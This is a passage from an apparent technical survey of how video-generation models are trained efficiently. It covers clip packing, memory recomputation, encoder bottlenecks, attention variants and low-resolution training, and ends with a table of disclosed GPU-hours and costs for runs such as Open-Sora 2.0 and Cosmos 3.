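The simplest remedy is to group similar clips. *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on a 30-billion-parameter generator, describes sorting clips into five groups by duration, so that every clip in a group has the same number of latent frames. NVIDIA instead packs clips of different sizes into one sequence of up to 74,000 tokens and restricts attention to tokens within the same clip. If the next clip doesn't fit into the remaining space, the program sets it aside and looks for a smaller one. This filled the sequences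 8 percent better and sped up training accordingly.

Packing gives each GPU the same number of tokens, but not the same amount of attention computation. One clip of 72,000 tokens requires eight times as much attention computation as eight clips of 9,000 tokens each. With the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5, the single clip would need about 2.3 times as much computation overall, so a GPU with the short clips would spend more than half of each step waiting for the GPU with the long one. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA has all the GPUs draw from the same kind of data in a given step, such as 720p video or still images. This raised training speed by 54 percent, the largest single gain in the report. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) describes a more direct method, used for an interactive world model trained on sequences of up to 360,000 tokens. The method estimates the FLOPs for each example and balances those instead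 of the token counts.

### Running out of memory

The backward pass needs the intermediate results, or activations, from every layer of the forward pass. For a 14-billion-parameter generator and a single sequence of a million tokens, *Wan* puts the activations at more than 8 terabytes. Storing them alone would take at least 57 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

A program can instead store only the input to each layer and recalculate everything else when the backward pass needs it. This saves a great deal of memory but effectively adds a second forward pass, which increases the computation by a third, from about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token to 8.

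Selective recomputation reduces this penalty by also storing the results that save the most work for the memory they use. Cosmos 3 stores the outputs of attention because they are small but take a lot of computation to recalculate. Storing them made the 16-billion-parameter model train 13 percent faster without changing its numerical results. Cosmos-Predict2.5 first selects the operations that take the least computation to recalculate, and adds larger ones only if memory is still short.

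### Encoders that hold up the main model

*Wan* attributes more than 85 percent of its training computation to the main transformer and the rest to the text and video encoders. But an encoder can cause delays out of proportion to its share of the computation, because the main transformer can't start on a clip until the encoder has finished.

NVIDIA ran into this with the VAE in Cosmos 3, which took up most of the forward pass in the smaller models. The encoder originally handled four frames at a time, too few to keep a GPU busy. Engineers raised this to 12 frames at 720p and 68 at 256p, then compiled the encoder into more efficient machine code, which cut the encoding time by a further 52 percent. But the program needed 45 compiled versions for different picture shapes and modes, which added 15 minutes to every start. The engineers reduced this to less than a minute by having each GPU compile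 one version and share it.

Developers could avoid the delay by encoding all the footage in advance and storing the latents. NVIDIA encodes during training so that it can crop or alter each clip first. When several GPUs share a long clip, each should encode only its own part, plus a small overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that if every GPU encodes the whole clip, splitting the main model's work solves only part of the problem.

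An encoder that trains along with the main model causes another delay, because it can't update its parameters until the main model finishes its backward pass. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model with a separate 0.4-billion-parameter encoder to one with extra vision layers inside the main network. The model with built-in vision layers trained faster, although those layers needed about 95 percent as many FLOPs as the encoder. In another comparison, a compiled encoder came within 0.2 percent of the speed of the built-in layers, so better software can remove most of the difference.

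Developers sometimes also divide a model's layers among GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. The encoder comes first, and its work differs from that of the later layers, so the other GPUs may have to wait. *DeepSeek-VL2* (2024) describes dividing the encoder's layers finely to even out the load. Images still slowed training in *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), where 160 A100s processed 90 billion tokens of plain text a day but only 70 billion of text with images.

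### Keeping the GPUs supplied

At its measured speed, the largest Cosmos 3 model would process about 620 seconds of 720p footage every second on 2,048 GPUs. CPUs would have to decode that footage into about 41 GB of raw pixels every second. Training at low resolution increases the decoding load because a second of 256p video has only 360 tokens. At the same token rate, the GPUs would need more than 9,000 seconds of footage every second, and much of it starts as larger files that the program must decode and shrink. *DeltaRAE* (2026), a paper on compressing long videos, describes decoding directly at reduced resolution to save memory.

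NVIDIA's program loads and decodes clips in the background so that the next batch is ready when the GPUs finish the current one. It also fetches one batch from every source before training starts, because the first read from a source can be very slow. If one GPU delays the others too long, the whole run may stop with a time-out error.

Regularly saving a copy of the model to storage, in case of a failure, can also delay training. For the largest Cosmos 3 model, each save took 167 seconds on average and more than 12 minutes at worst. Letting training continue during the half-hourly saves, rather than pausing it, reduced total training time by 9 percent.

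Custom attention code also raised the 16-billion-parameter model's training speed by 22 percent, and compiling the transformer raised it by 41 percent. NVIDIA measured these gains in separate comparisons, so multiplying them wouldn't give a reliable total. After all this work, training reached only 23 percent of the GPUs' peak speed for the 16-billion-parameter model and 30 percent for the 64-billion-parameter one.

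### Cheaper attention and what it misses

Developers can also reduce the computation attention takes by letting each token draw on fewer others. In factorised attention, each token first draws on the other tokens in its own frame, then on the tokens at the same position in other frames. A Cosmos-Predict2.5 clip has 24 latent frames of 3,520 tokens each. Full attention would compare 7.1 billion pairs of tokens in each layer, while factorised attention would compare 0.3 billion, about 24 times fewer.

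The method's weakness is moving objects. A ball crossing the picture is in a different patch in each frame, so the model can't connect its positions directly and has to pass information between them in several steps. This may be why open generators moved away from the method. According to the 2024 survey *The Dawn of Video Generation*, the Open-Sora-Plan project replaced it with full attention to capture connections between distant parts of a video. Open-Sora 2.0 also uses full attention.

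Windowed attention lets each token attend only to nearby tokens, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the clip. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) uses it inside a visual encoder, where nearby patches matter most and the main model can still connect distant ones afterwards. Restricting attention across time is a more serious limitation. If someone hides a key and fetches it two minutes later, a model with a 16-second window can't connect the two events unless something else carries the information forward.

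*StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses words for this. Its 7-billion-parameter model comments on live sport, keeping the last 16 seconds of video and a longer record of its own commentary. The model trained with full attention on 24-second pieces, each overlapping the next by 12 seconds, so it never had to process a whole match in training. It could then comment on games lasting more than two hours. Anything it didn't mention is lost after leaving the 16-second window, which is acceptable for commentary but would be a problem for finding the key.

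*DeltaRAE* divides a one-minute video of 1,440 frames into chunks of 240 and skips computing blocked connections between chunks. With this method, doubling the video from 720 to 1,440 frames doubled the time per training step. Full attention would have quadrupled the time, but it wouldn't have fit in memory at 1,440 frames.

Sparse attention, as in *AdaCluster* and *WaveAlign*, keeps only the connections that seem to matter most for a particular video, so it can keep a connection between distant frames that a fixed window would cut. But the program has to estimate which connections matter, and it may drop an important one. Both papers use the method to generate videos with a trained model. Using it during training is probably harder, since the important connections change as the model learns.

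Making fewer comparisons also doesn't always save time, because GPUs work fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers. *Hy-Nomas* notes that standard attention code handles irregular patterns inefficiently, and its developers had to use specialised code to benefit from skipping comparisons.

### Starting with small pictures

Most of the generators described here were trained on low-resolution footage first, because training at high resolution is much slower. In Open-Sora 2.0, a frame of 768 by 768 pixels has nine times as many tokens as one of 256 by 256, and training on 129-frame clips was 40 times slower at the larger size. The developers therefore used 70 million clips at low resolution and only 5 million at high resolution. The high-resolution stage still took 37 percent of the budget.

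A model can learn how people walk or how water flows from low-resolution video, but not fine texture or small lettering. The developers found that low-resolution output looked blurry even when the movement was good. They also found that switching to high resolution went more smoothly when the model received a starting image and only had to animate it.

Meta first trained Movie Gen on still images, because a video had up to 32 times as many tokens as an image. Training on images and video from the start gave clearly worse results for the same GPU time. The model then processed 395 million clips at 256 pixels, counting repeats, and 74 million at 768 pixels. If clips were about the same length in both stages, the 768-pixel stage had 16 percent of the clips but more than 60 percent of the video tokens.

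Developers can do the same with clip length. Assran and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 mostly on shorter clips, then finished with 64-frame clips while gradually shrinking the training updates. Accuracy on COIN, a test of recognising tasks in instructional videos, rose from 89.1 to 90.7 percent. On Something-Something v2, it rose only from 75.1 to 75.3 percent, but reached 76.5 percent when the last stage also used larger frames. The smaller updates probably account for part of these gains, so the experiment doesn't show how much the longer clips contributed.

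NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 256p, 480p and 720p video together throughout pretraining, rather than in sequence. This takes more compute at the start, but the model learns fine detail from the beginning and engineers don't have to decide when to move to the next stage.

Compressing the footage more strongly can also save computation. The Open-Sora team built an autoencoder that reduced a five-second clip from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and made training 5.2 times faster. But the generator learned more slowly from the denser latents, its videos were blurry, and the team ran out of computation before training had fully converged. A gain in throughput can therefore overstate the computation saved.

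### What developers have disclosed

The table lists training runs for which developers have published at least what hardware they used. The GPU-hours for Cosmos 3 are estimates based on its token counts and measured speed, and they don't include interruptions or later training stages.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 2024 | 1.1 billion | H100s | 35,000 |
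| Movie Gen | 2024 | 30 billion | up to 6,144 H100s | undisclosed |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 2025 | about 11 billion | up to 224 H200s | 99,840 |
| StreamingVLM (fine-tuning only) | 2025 | 7 billion | H100s | about 3,100 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2026 | 16 billion | 1,024 GB200s | about 1.5 million |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 2026 | 64 billion | 2,048 GB200s | about 2.4 million |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mid-trained on video | 2026 | 1.7 billion | 128 H100s | undisclosed |

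Open-Sora 2.0 is the only one of these models with a published training cost, $199,600. That figure covers one successful run and excludes failed experiments, data preparation, salaries and the training of Flux, the 11-billion-parameter image generator the model started from. Its developers estimate that Movie Gen and a similar model cost five to ten times as much. In early 2025, human judges found Open-Sora 2.0 competitive with leading generators of the time, so a small company could then build a good five-second video generator with a training run of about $200,000 if it started from an existing image model.

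The mid-training run by Hwang and colleagues was much smaller. It took 27,300 steps of 256 clips each, for a total of 64.4 billion tokens, and the formula gives about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. At 30 percent of peak speed, this would take about five hours on the 128 GPUs, not counting the visual encoder. Many university groups can therefore afford experiments of this kind, which should make the result easier to repeat.

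Cosmos 3 Super is the largest training run of 2026 with published figures. NVIDIA pretrained it on 17.9 trillion tokens, which would take about seven weeks on 2,048 GB200 GPUs at the measured speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost nearly $5 million, but that price is for the H200, and the GB200 is newer and more expensive. The smaller Nano processed more tokens, 31.1 trillion, but needed fewer GPU-hours because each token passes through only 8 billion parameters.

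Companies with leading commercial models rarely disclose how much computation they use to train on video. Google hasn't done so for Gemini 4 or Gemini Omni, nor has OpenAI for Sora 2. Outside estimates therefore rest on little evidence. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video's environmental impact, bases its training figures on a few published runs of small open models, scaled up to allow for research and development. It assumes 20 to 40 training runs a year across the industry. Halving that number lowers its estimate of 2026 emissions by 16.6 percent, so on these assumptions training causes about a third of the total and generating videos for users causes most of the rest.
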